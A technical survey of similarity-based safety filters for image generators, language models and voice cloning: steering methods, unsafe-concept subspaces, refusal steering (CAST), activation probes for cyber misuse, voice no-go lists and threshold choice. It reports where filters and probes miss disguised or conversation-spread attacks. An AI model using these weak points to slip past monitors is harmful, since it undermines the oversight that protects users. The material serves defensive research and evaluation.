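These results can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures and test sets. But Li and colleagues tested IGD and Wukong alongside CSTI, and CSTI had the highest average on every generator. The table also shows that detectors that rely on the prompt's effect work from step 5, while those that need something like a picture start at step 20 or halfway through.

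### Steering instead of stopping

A system that can measure unwanted content during generation can also push the picture away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion, Schramowski's 2023 method behind the Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline, does this by adding a third run of the network at each step, with a list of unwanted subjects as its prompt. With e_u for the resulting noise prediction, the generator uses

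e = e₀ + s [(e_p − e₀) − μ (e_u − e₀)]

The method sets μ separately for each entry of the prediction. μ is 0 where e_p exceeds e_u by more than a threshold, and positive elsewhere, up to a maximum of 1. In the earlier example, e₀ was 0.2 and e_p was 0.3. If e_u is 0.4, then μ is 1 and the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55. The correction therefore lowers the value from e₀, whereas ordinary guidance raised it to 0.95.

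The method can also wait a few steps before correcting the image. Waiting preserves the composition, but the early steps determine much of what the image shows, so a later correction can change only the details.

In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) criticise this design for responding in much the same way to mildly and severely unsafe prompts. The recommended settings support this criticism, because μ reaches its maximum as soon as the two predictions differ by 0.01 and so works almost like a switch. Yu and Moon also found that the strongest setting changes large parts of the picture unrelated to the unwanted content, and sometimes produces a different picture that is just as unsafe.

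Their method, SP-Guard, sets the strength of its correction by cosine similarity. It treats e_p − e₀ as the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture and e_u − e₀ as the direction of an unwanted concept. It averages the cosine between the two over the first 10 steps, takes the highest average among the listed concepts, and multiplies it by 4 to get the strength. A prompt with a cosine of 0.6 gets a strength of 2.4, one with 0.05 gets 0.2, and one with a negative cosine gets no correction. The multiplier falls to 1 in later steps to avoid damaging the picture. A mask limits the correction to the tenth of the entries where the unwanted concept has the largest effect.

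SP-Guard is a similarity filter that recomputes its reference vector at every step, because the direction of "nudity" depends on the current latent. It uses the similarity to set how much the image changes, and has no threshold for rejecting a request.

Yu and Moon measured the share of pictures that four image classifiers flagged, on average, and how much steering changed each picture's appearance. They measured that change with LPIPS, which is 0 for identical pictures.

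| Method | Flagged, I2P | Flagged, disguised set A | Flagged, disguised set B | Visual change, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.2% | 78.5% | 67.3% | 0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weakest | 19.5% | 74.7% | 64.0% | 0.17 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 10.0% | 33.8% | 41.9% | 0.56 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 48.6% | 0.39 |

SP-Guard's pictures were safer than those of existing methods on only one of the paper's four collections of unsafe prompts, although the abstract describes them as safer. On the other three, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion left fewer flagged pictures. SP-Guard's real advantage is that it comes close to the same safety while changing the pictures less. With disguised prompts, a quarter to a half of the pictures were still flagged, so neither method is reliable enough to work alone against them.

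*Avoiding Generative Model Writer's Block With Embedding Nudging* (Zand and Nasr, 2024) describes a method that acts only after an output filter rejects a picture, so only rejected requests need extra computation. The system adjusts the latent to make it less similar to stored unwanted examples, while keeping it close to the original, and generates again. Zand and Nasr tested this on pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorised from its training data, and none of the new versions counted as a copy. They did not test broad concepts such as violence, which are harder to move away from than one particular picture.

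### A refusal or a different picture

Zand and Nasr object that filters which only block leave the user with nothing. Wang and colleagues add that many risky requests could still lead to an acceptable picture. In their tests, InGuard's alteration step made 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, with a second classifier meant to catch the rest. They also compared the full system with ordinary prompt and output checks that refuse whatever they flag. Both systems kept at least 97% of requests from ending in an unsafe picture, counting refusals as safe. But InGuard refused or noticeably changed only 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the ordinary checks. The alteration step explains only part of this gap, because the thresholds differed and InGuard's prompt classifier was also more accurate.

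A false alarm matters less with steering, because the user still gets a picture. In Zand and Nasr's study, 200 people compared steered pictures with the originals and were asked which better matched the prompt. Just over 40% had no preference and 32% preferred the original. That is encouraging for users who want any good picture on a subject, but Zand and Nasr didn't ask participants how they would feel about a change made without telling them.

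When a filter refuses a request, users know it has acted and can rephrase the request, complain or use another service. If it silently changes the image instead, they may blame the model or not notice. In some of InGuard's published examples, a gory scene becomes a medical one or a cartoon character disappears. A historian who asks for a battlefield and gets a tidy camp has a misleading picture and no sign that it was changed. Liu, Zhang and Long similarly object that models whose developers have edited out a concept misinterpret users' requests. They also point out that leading commercial systems, such as Google's Imagen in Gemini, refuse instead.

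Steering also saves no computation. Safe Latent Diffusion runs the network three times per step instead of two, even for harmless requests, while CSTI adds almost no computation to the requests it accepts.

Yu and Moon argue that their similarity score makes steering transparent, because users and operators can see when and why the system intervened. The score makes this transparency possible, but users benefit only if the operator shows it to them. A short notice under the picture would be enough, though it would also show people trying to evade the filter that it had intervened, just as a refusal would.

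## Is one reference vector per concept enough?

Most of the filters described so far represent an unwanted concept by a single vector. Some methods go further and treat all unsafe content as one compact region that a small set of directions can capture. This would let an operator build the reference once and use it for every prompt. If the assumption is wrong, the filter will miss unsafe content outside the region and interfere with harmless content inside it.

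### A subspace in place of a vector

A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a few given ones. Two vectors that point in different directions, for example, give a flat plane through the origin. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, use a subspace as their reference. They embed several words or phrases for the unwanted content with the generator's text encoder and make these embeddings the columns of a matrix C. The part of a vector p that lies in the subspace is P_C p, where

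P_C = C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

and the distance from p to the subspace is ‖p − P_C p‖. With a single word in C, this distance equals ‖p‖ √(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine similarity between p and that word. A subspace is therefore an extension of the ordinary reference vector, except that it ignores signs. A vector that points directly away from the unwanted word also lies in the subspace.

SAFREE tests each token of a prompt by leaving it out. It averages the embeddings of the remaining tokens and measures how far this average is from the subspace. A large distance suggests that the missing token moved the prompt closer to the unwanted content. SAFREE flags the token if the distance is more than 1% above the average distance for the other tokens.

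In a two-dimensional version of the "a man gets murdered" example, the unwanted concept is (1, 0), "murdered" is (0.8, 0.6) and each of the other words is (0, 1). The distance to the subspace is the second number. Without "murdered", the average is (0, 1), at a distance of 1. Without any one of the other words, it is (0.27, 0.87), at a distance of 0.87. SAFREE flags "murdered" because 1 is well over 1% above 0.87. It then removes the part of the token that lies in the subspace, leaving (0, 0.6), and generates a picture from the altered prompt. The full method also keeps altered tokens within the span of the prompt's own embeddings and adjusts the latent during denoising.

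The rule compares a prompt's tokens only with one another, so it can flag a token even in a completely harmless prompt. To limit the damage, SAFREE uses the altered prompt for more denoising steps when the projection has changed it more:

steps = 10 / (1 + e^(cos − 1))

Here cos is the similarity between the original and projected prompts. The formula gives 5 steps for a cosine of 1 and 7 for a cosine of 0, so the strength hardly varies.

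SAFREE's pooled subspace clearly helps, but it still lets a lot of nudity through. Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four collections of disguised prompts for nudity. Without protection, 70% to 99% of the prompts produced nudity, depending on the collection. With SAFREE, 11% to 59% did, compared with 48% to 84% for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, Ahn and Jung independently tested SAFREE on version 1.5. A nudity detector counted 263 exposed body parts in the pictures, down from 851 without SAFREE.

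### Is "unsafe" one region?

Park and colleagues tested the assumption behind SAFREE. They had a language model write 30 words or short phrases for each of seven categories (harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence). They embedded these terms with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, and did the same for harmless categories.

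The researchers compared subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own subspace. The angles are all 0 degrees if the subspaces coincide and all 90 degrees if they are perpendicular. The researchers also report an overlap score, the average squared cosine of these angles, which runs from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the angle that would give each overlap if all the principal angles were equal.

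| Subspaces compared | Overlap | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Same unsafe category, two samples of 5 terms | 0.342 | 54° |
| Same unsafe category, two samples of 10 terms | 0.563 | 41° |
| Same unsafe category, two samples of 20 terms | 0.646 | 37° |
| Same harmless category, two samples of 20 terms | 0.728 | 31° |
| Different unsafe categories | 0.028 | 80° |
| Unrelated harmless categories | 0.021 | 82° |
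| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 | 74° |

The subspace for a category depends heavily on the choice of words. Even the overlap for 20 terms may be too high, because two samples of 20 from a list of 30 must share at least 10 terms, unless the lists were longer than the paper describes.

Different unsafe categories overlap only slightly more than unrelated harmless ones. The groups of dog breeds, an example of a coherent family, overlap nearly three times as much. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by about 0.01.

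These results don't rule out a direction common to all seven categories. For both tests, Park and colleagues first subtracted each category's average embedding, so they compared how the terms vary around the average, whereas a filter like FAST uses the average itself. Seven categories can vary in unrelated ways and still all lie on the same side of harmless text. The researchers' linear classifier, described in the first section, suggests that they do, since it detected most new unsafe terms with one reference vector for all seven categories.

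The researchers also tested whether a pooled subspace extends to a category that nobody listed. They built the subspace from six categories and measured how much of a seventh it captured. For a single vector p, the captured share is ‖P_C p‖² / ‖p‖². The subspace captured far less of the seventh category than of the other six, and adding more directions did not close the gap. Some gap is expected because a subspace always fits best the words used to build it. Still, an operator who lists six kinds of unwanted content can't rely on a pooled subspace to catch a seventh.

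Finally, Park and colleagues measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions along which a set of vectors varies. If the variation is spread evenly over two directions, the effective rank is 2. If one direction accounts for 90% of the variation and the other for 10%, it is about 1.4. A single unsafe category had an effective rank of about 22, and the seven categories together had an effective rank of 187.

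Those numbers are close to the highest possible, because 30 terms can vary in at most 29 directions around their average, and 210 terms in at most 209. Any varied list of the same length might give similar values. The result shows that unsafe terms vary in more than the handful of directions that SAFREE's approach would ideally require, but not that they are more scattered than other vocabulary.

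### Coverage against selectivity

A reference has good coverage if it captures many kinds of unwanted content, and good selectivity if it doesn't capture harmless content. Park and colleagues argue that a fixed subspace has to trade coverage against selectivity. A subspace with few directions misses much of the unwanted content, and adding directions to capture more of it also captures some harmless content.

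Removing a large subspace distorts even vectors that have nothing to do with the unwanted content. By a rough calculation, removing k of 768 dimensions from a randomly oriented vector reduces its squared length by a fraction k/768 on average. With 16 dimensions removed, the result has a cosine of about 0.99 with the original. With 187 removed, the cosine falls to 0.87. A large subspace also affects a filter that rejects prompts, because it captures more of every prompt and so raises the scores of harmless ones.

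Harmless terms on neighbouring subjects, such as surgery or historical battles, are affected more than this average. When Park and colleagues removed the pooled unsafe subspace, the unsafe terms changed most, as intended, followed by the neighbouring terms. These kept less similarity to their original embeddings than general harmless terms did, and fewer of their ten nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. Removing more directions made this worse and began to affect general terms as well. The ordering was the same with two other text encoders, T5 and the larger OpenCLIP encoder from SDXL.

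Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, found similar side effects in models whose weights had been edited to remove unsafe concepts. They had a language model write ten harmless phrases close to each unsafe category, including figures of speech such as "burning desire", and measured how far the edits had moved the result for each phrase towards the result for an empty prompt. In two of the three edited models, the harmless phrases had moved slightly further than the unsafe concepts, and in the third, about three quarters as far.

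### A harmless twin for each phrase

Park and colleagues propose a different kind of reference. Their method, CALM, gives each unsafe phrase a harmless counterpart. "Shooting" is paired with "photography", for example, and "vandalism" with "mural painting". For a prompt x, an unsafe phrase u and its counterpart b, CALM computes the margin

m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b)

A positive margin means that the prompt is closer to the unsafe phrase than to the harmless one. Here is how this differs from a fixed threshold, with invented numbers:

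| Prompt | Similarity to unsafe phrase | Similarity to harmless twin | Fixed threshold of 0.30 | Margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.34 | Rejected | Passes (−0.03) |
| B | 0.28 | 0.22 | Passes | Flagged (0.06) |

Prompt A could be about a photo shoot. It is similar to the unsafe phrase but more similar to the harmless one. Prompt B is less similar to the unsafe phrase than Prompt A is, but it has no equally good harmless reading.

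The subtraction helps because embeddings have a lot in common whatever their subject. Ahn and Jung found that even the safe prompts least similar to unsafe ones had positive similarities to the vector for "nudity". Subtracting removes from the margin whatever the unsafe phrase and its twin share, just as FAST's subtraction removes what two groups of faces have in common.

CALM has 30 pairs for each of the seven categories. It combines a category's margins into one score:

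score = 0.1 × ln[(e^(m₁/0.1) + … + e^(m₃₀/0.1)) / 30]

If no category has a positive score, CALM leaves the prompt alone. Otherwise it acts on the highest-scoring categories, up to three.

When the margins are small, this score behaves more like their average than like a smooth version of the largest margin, which is how Park and colleagues describe it. Suppose one pair has a margin of 0.10 and the other 29 each have −0.02. The score is −0.013, close to the average of −0.016, so CALM does nothing despite one clear match. The average margin is the prompt's component along one vector, the average difference between the unsafe phrases and their twins, so for small margins CALM comes close to using a single reference vector per category.

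To edit a prompt, CALM scales that vector to length 1, giving q. It then moves every token whose cosine with q is above −0.05 just far enough to the harmless side. With q = (1, 0), a token (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.05, 0.8). Even a token at right angles to q, which has no measurable connection with the category, changes slightly. During the first 30% of denoising, CALM makes a similar correction to the predicted noise.

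The main differences from SAFREE are the harmless twins and the separate treatment of each category. To test both changes, Park and colleagues compared three ways of editing embeddings, each with 16 directions. A pooled unsafe subspace damaged harmless terms most, a pooled subspace of differences between unsafe phrases and their twins did less damage, and separate subspaces for each category did the least.

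CALM also stopped more unwanted pictures than SAFREE. On three collections of disguised prompts for nudity, 8% to 18% of prompts still produced nudity with CALM, compared with 28% to 60% with SAFREE. On a dataset with 20 kinds of harmful content, each method produced only 200 pictures. A language model that can read images judged 23 of CALM's unsafe (11.5%) and 41 of SAFREE's (20.5%). CALM was least effective on FLUX.1, one of the newer generators, where 43% of the disguised prompts in one collection still produced nudity, down from 73%.

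### Two lists

The token-by-token check in *PurifyGen* makes a similar comparison between its unwanted and clean lists, each of which defines a subspace. With P_C and P_R for the two projections, a token p is risky if

‖p − P_C p‖ ≤ ‖p − P_R p‖

By Pythagoras's theorem, this is the same as ‖P_C p‖ ≥ ‖P_R p‖. A token is risky if the unwanted subspace captures at least as much of it as the clean one does. If a token of length 1 has a component of length 0.5 in the unwanted subspace and 0.6 in the clean one, it counts as safe. Both lists need a similar number of entries for this to be fair, since a longer list spans more directions and captures more of any token. PurifyGen then removes the unwanted component of each risky token and adds its clean component. (The printed formula for the removal step would keep the unwanted part and discard the rest, so this follows the paper's description in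 words.)

The clean list seems to help. On one collection of disguised prompts, 12.6% still produced nudity with the full PurifyGen method, compared with 29.5% when it removed the unwanted component without adding the clean one.

Whether PurifyGen improves on SAFREE is less certain. The PurifyGen paper reports a 29.5% failure rate for SAFREE on the same collection, but Yoon and colleagues reported 11.4% for SAFREE, their own method, which is slightly better than PurifyGen's rate. Park and colleagues measured 27.8% for SAFREE, which supports the higher figure. Differences in test set-up can evidently change the measured failure rate by as much as the claimed improvements.

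### Sets of examples

A filter can represent a concept with many stored examples, which can cover a scattered or curved region that no single direction fits. Disciplined Diffusion, the nearest-neighbour system by Zhang and colleagues, works this way. Its trained layer first moves the embeddings of unwanted and harmless prompts further apart. The system performed best with about 11 neighbours. With only one, it can mistake a harmless prompt for an explicit one because the two share a suggestive word. With 20 or more, it includes examples that have little to do with the prompt.

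Zhang and colleagues report that their system removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in unprotected pictures. In a separate test, removing the trained layer that rearranges the latent space lowered the rate from 92.8% to 83.2%, so the rearrangement helped.

But the figures are hard to reconcile. The full system scores 99.5% in the main results and 92.8% in the test without the trained layer, apparently on the same prompts. The detector flags 98% or 99% of nudity prompts, so blocking flagged prompts outright should remove nearly all the nudity, but the version that does this removed only 74.5%. The paper also contradicts itself about whether a higher threshold flags more prompts or fewer. Comparing sets is a reasonable idea, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

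The examples can also be pictures. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, steer denoising away from a set of unwanted images without a text description. When Park and colleagues added this method to SAFREE, the share of disguised prompts in one collection that still produced nudity fell from 27.8% to 15.2%.

### Cluster centres

Vice and colleagues take an intermediate approach, storing the average embedding of labelled prompts for each of seven unsafe categories. They also add a safe counterpart for each category, such as "full clothing" for sexual content. A new prompt gets the label of the nearest of these 14 points. This would be the nearest-mean rule that FAST uses if there were only one unsafe and one safe point. Because there are 14, the boundary consists of several flat pieces and can fit a more complicated region.

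The method correctly recognised 98.7% of the prompts in I2P as inappropriate and 100% of those in a second dataset. Every prompt in I2P counts as unwanted, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% there. The unsafe points come from whole prompts and the safe ones from short descriptions, so a long harmless prompt might land near an unsafe point because of its length or style.

The method was much worse at naming the category, with 42.0% accuracy on I2P and 25.4% on the second dataset, partly because a prompt can belong to several categories while the dataset lists only one. Vice and colleagues wanted to use the category to choose a safe direction for steering, but in their steering experiments they used the datasets' labels instead of the detector's so that its mistakes wouldn't affect the results.

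Mistakes of this kind can seriously weaken any method that picks a category first. Park and colleagues tested SAFREE together with CASG, which selects only the most relevant category for each prompt. The share of disguised prompts that still produced nudity rose from 27.8% to 72.2%, possibly because CASG chose the wrong category and the filter then targeted the wrong content. CALM reduces this risk by acting on up to three categories. When it acted on all seven, it prevented nudity about as well, but the pictures matched their prompts less closely.

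### Which space, and whose words

Park and colleagues tested the geometry of text encoders and left the generator's internal representations to future work. A concept that is scattered in one space can be compact in another. CSTI, the detector from the previous section that uses activations inside the generator, caught most unwanted requests with one reference vector for nudity and another for violence. A single vector per concept can therefore work well when it is derived from labelled examples of both unwanted and harmless requests in a suitable space, though the case against using one vector for everything unsafe is stronger.

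CALM needs pairs of phrases instead of such examples, but their exact wording seems to matter little. Park and colleagues had two other language models write new pairs for all seven categories, and the share of disguised prompts that succeeded stayed between 1% and 21% on all three collections. In a small test with 30 prompts, using a quarter of the original pairs made no clear difference either. This fits the earlier observation that CALM relies largely on averages, which change less with wording than a whole subspace does.

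People may disagree about which concepts to list as unsafe. The self-harm list includes "depression" as an unsafe concept, paired with "low mood", and the sexual list includes "intimacy". A health charity that wants a poster about depression might object to the first choice, and a couples' counsellor might object to the second. A language model can generate such pairs in seconds, and Park and colleagues used the output without manual selection. If an operator does the same, the model's output determines what the filter treats as unsafe.

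## Does the method work for text and synthetic voices?

A filter can compare a language model's internal vectors, called hidden states, with a reference vector, much as CSTI does with the activations of an image generator. The model splits text into tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a new hidden state for it.

### A vector that switches refusal on

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. If h is the hidden state at some layer and v is a vector that represents refusal, the model continues with

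h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Used on every prompt, this makes a model refuse almost everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add v only when the prompt passes a similarity test against a second vector, the condition vector c. They call the method CAST.

To find c for harmful prompts, they had a language model write 4,050 such prompts across 45 categories and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset of mostly harmless requests. For each prompt, they averaged the hidden states of all its tokens at a given layer. They then subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation. Unlike FAST's difference of means, this calculation doesn't use the labels, so it separates harmful from harmless prompts only if that difference is the largest source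 of variation in the data. It may also pick up differences in style between the two sources.

The score is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c:

score = cos(h, p), where p = ((h · c) / (c · c)) c

This equals the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c. With c = (1, 0), the hidden states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) have cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with c, but both score 0.6. In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply a squashing function to p, which does not restore the sign. Like SAFREE's subspace, the score does not distinguish between vectors that point towards the reference and vectors that point away from it.

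On three of the seven models in the main test, harmful prompts had low scores, so a high score does not always indicate harm. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, CAST acts when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048. In Zephyr Beta, it acts when the score at layer 2 is above 0.558. A grid search finds these settings by trying combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison, and keeping the one with the highest F1 on the training prompts. An operator has to repeat the search for every model and condition.

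CAST runs the test once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the refusal vector at later layers (15 and 17 to 24 in Hermes 2 Pro) for every token of the answer, and the model then writes the refusal itself.

### Refusals on seven models

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, none of which were used to build the vectors. Each cell gives the refusal rate for harmful prompts, then for harmless ones.

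| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8%, 0.0% | 100%, 96.4% | 90.7%, 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7%, 3.0% | 84.4%, 80.6% | 86.7%, 3.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2%, 0.6% | 77.1%, 46.0% | 69.8%, 1.8% |
| OLMo | 53.1%, 5.2% | 93.3%, 89.6% | 86.2%, 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8%, 0.2% | 99.3%, 94.8% | 88.2%, 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3%, 1.0% | 98.0%, 91.8% | 83.3%, 2.4% |
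| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8%, 2.4% | 99.1%, 98.6% | 83.3%, 3.0% |

These are not detection rates, because a model may refuse a prompt that CAST missed, or answer one that CAST caught. But the table allows a rough estimate. Suppose CAST catches a share d of the harmful prompts, and the model refuses the rest at its usual rate. For Hermes 2 Pro,

83.3 = 98.0 d + 19.3 (1 − d)

which gives d = 0.81. The same calculation puts the detection rate between 76% and 83% on six of the models, and the false refusal rate between 0.6% and 7.0%. (It fails for the larger Qwen model, which refused slightly more with CAST than with the vector always on.) So one vector catches about four in five harmful prompts, and the model's own training accounts for some of the remaining refusals.

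The test was fairly easy, since one of the harmless Alpaca prompts is a question about which continent Tunisia is in. The measure of refusal is also loose, because it counts any answer containing words such as "illegal" or "consequences" as a refusal, so a model that gave harmful help along with a warning could be counted as refusing.

A second experiment controlled for style better. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,300 Alpaca prompts to be about sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health, while keeping the sentence structure similar. An operator can combine the resulting vectors into rules, such as refusing anything about hate speech or legal advice, or reverse a test so that the model refuses everything except health questions. The reversed rule also worked on four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. The operator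 of a specialised assistant can therefore list the subjects it allows instead of trying to list every unsafe one. The reversed rule worked best when the allowed subject was very different from the others.

### Probes at the large developers

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe's weights serve as the reference vector. The model already computes these activations, so the check adds very little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

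*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers. It sets every system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, which is far stricter than the 5% used to test CSTI. At this setting, the best probe resisted attacks almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were also more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to pair them.

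Google DeepMind has described its probes in more detail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, flagged** | | |
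| Short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Cybersecurity conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks, missed** | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised by known methods | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by a language model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

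The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it is much weaker on attacks that develop over a conversation and on the second kind of disguise. Sending the 8% of cases where its results were least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. These figures come from research probes that informed the ones Google now uses in Gemini. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe makes the first check.

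### How much text counts as one item?

An image filter usually makes one decision per picture, but a probe can score every token in a text, so its developers have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains ten harmful ones in a row that score 5 each, while the rest score −1. Another text is harmless except for one stray token that scores 5. The filter flags a text if its combined score is above 0.

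| Text | Average of all scores | Highest single score | Highest average over 10 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful tokens | −0.94 | 5 | 5 |
| One stray token | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |

The overall average misses the harmful passage, just as a long prompt dilutes an unwanted concept in a CLIP embedding. The highest single score flags both texts. Only the short window classifies both correctly.

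Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the attacks. A probe that added up several maximum scores missed none, but flagged 82.1% of the harmless prompts. The selected probe reached 3.0% and 1.2% by taking weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and using the highest.

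A probe can stop an answer partway through only if it reads the answer as well as the prompt. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built such a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. It reads one layer, compresses each token's 5,120 activations to 64 numbers, and uses them to update a running memory of the conversation. This is much more complex than using a single reference vector. The full probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 83.3% for a version without the memory. The full probe improved with more data, up to about a million labelled passages, whereas CAST's performance levelled off quickly.

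For training, a language model divided conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled every passage separately. The same probe has quite different error rates depending on the unit:

- It flagged 0.8% of the passages in entirely harmless conversations.
- It flagged 5.4% of those conversations at least once.
- It flagged 21.0% of the harmless passages in conversations that also contained harmful ones, although many of these looked harmful when the researchers read them.

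The probe is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation because it checks more passages. If each passage had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 50 passages would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of conversation, and the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users. Its detection rate depends heavily on the threshold. When Alfano and colleagues set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations instead of 5%, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful passages.

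Timing matters for text but not for a finished picture, which an operator can hold back until the check is done. Among 2,828 conversations with harmful content, the probe raised its first alert before or during the first harmful passage in 66% and after it in 28%. It raised no alert in the other 6%. A late alert can still stop the rest of an answer, but the user may already have read the first part. In their speed tests, Alfano and colleagues held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, this reduced the system's output by 4.8% when the probe shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own.

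### Lists of protected voices

For voices, the natural thing to compare is a speaker embedding. An encoder learns to give recordings of the same person similar vectors, whatever the person is saying, and recordings of different people less similar ones. An operator can store a vector for each protected person and refuse to clone a voice whose vector is too close to a stored one. The check can run on a customer's uploaded sample before the system generates any speech.

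In a statement on Voice Engine, its voice generator, OpenAI said that any broad release of synthetic voices should come with a "no-go voice list" to block voices "too similar" to those of certain people (quoted in AIwire, 2024). OpenAI also wants services to verify that the original speaker has agreed. For ChatGPT's Voice Mode, which used Voice Engine from September 2023, OpenAI took the simpler approach of using only real voices that it had selected, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. If users can choose only from a fixed set of voices, the operator does not need to check their choice against a list of forbidden ones.

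ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, keeps a list of protected voices. Its *What are No-Go Voices?* says the safeguard blocks clones that "approximate the voices of prominent public figures". According to the company's *An update on our preparation for elections*, the list covers hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, and the company also takes action against users who try to generate blocked voices.

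"Too similar" and "approximate" don't specify a threshold, and the length of a list doesn't show how well it works. Assessing protected voice lists, or comparing them with the image filters or the probes, requires knowing the share of attempts to clone listed people that the filter stops and the share of other customers whose voices it refuses.

Even so, a person's voice is a better target than "violence". Two recordings either come from the same speaker or they don't, so testers can measure errors without first agreeing on a policy. Recordings of a voice vary, but they all come from one person, while violence includes battle paintings, crime reports and boxing matches, and people disagree about which of these to block. It is therefore easier to justify using a single vector for a voice than for violence.

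The boundary is still uncertain for relatives, impersonators and strangers who sound like a protected person. A longer list of protected people also leads to more wrongful refusals. If an ordinary customer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching each protected person, and the matches were independent, a list of 500 people would wrongly refuse about 4.9% of customers.

Similarity also can't show whether the speaker consented. If a politician wants to clone her voice for her own audiobook and a fraudster wants to clone it from a recording, the voice is the same, so the filter would have to treat both requests alike. Verifying that the person making the request is the speaker can distinguish them, and ElevenLabs requires a technological verification step for its Professional Voice Cloning tool.

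## How is the threshold chosen?

Every similarity filter, such as one that checks against a list of protected voices, needs a threshold that defines "too similar". In the formulas below, T is this threshold, α is the false refusal rate that the operator will accept, n is the number of harmless examples, and k is how many of them score at least as high as the new item.

| Rule | Formula | Used by |
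|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | T = a value that someone picks, often after trying several | Stable Diffusion's developers, Zhang and colleagues |
| Midpoint | T = ½ (average unwanted score + average harmless score) | Panda and AP |
| Most accurate | The T that classifies the most labelled examples correctly | Liu and colleagues |
| Fixed false refusal rate | The T that detects most while refusing at most α of harmless items | Li and colleagues, to compare detectors |
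| Rank among harmless examples | Block if (1 + k) / (n + 1) ≤ α | Li and colleagues, for CSTI itself |
| Lowest cost | The T with the lowest weighted sum of error rates | Kramár and colleagues |

### Setting the value by hand

Trying several thresholds is better than guessing, but the results can be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tried several and adopted 0.05. On one collection of disguised prompts, however, the fewest succeeded (19%) at a threshold of 0.20, not at the lowest value, which flags the most prompts. This can happen because their system alters flagged prompts instead of refusing them. If it refused them, flagging more prompts could never let more unwanted content through.

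Vice and colleagues' steering method also has a cosine threshold, but it controls the steering rather than rejecting anything. They tried values from 0.55 to 0.95 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the share of unsafe pictures from I2P prompts fell from 49.4% to 32.4%. The best value was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

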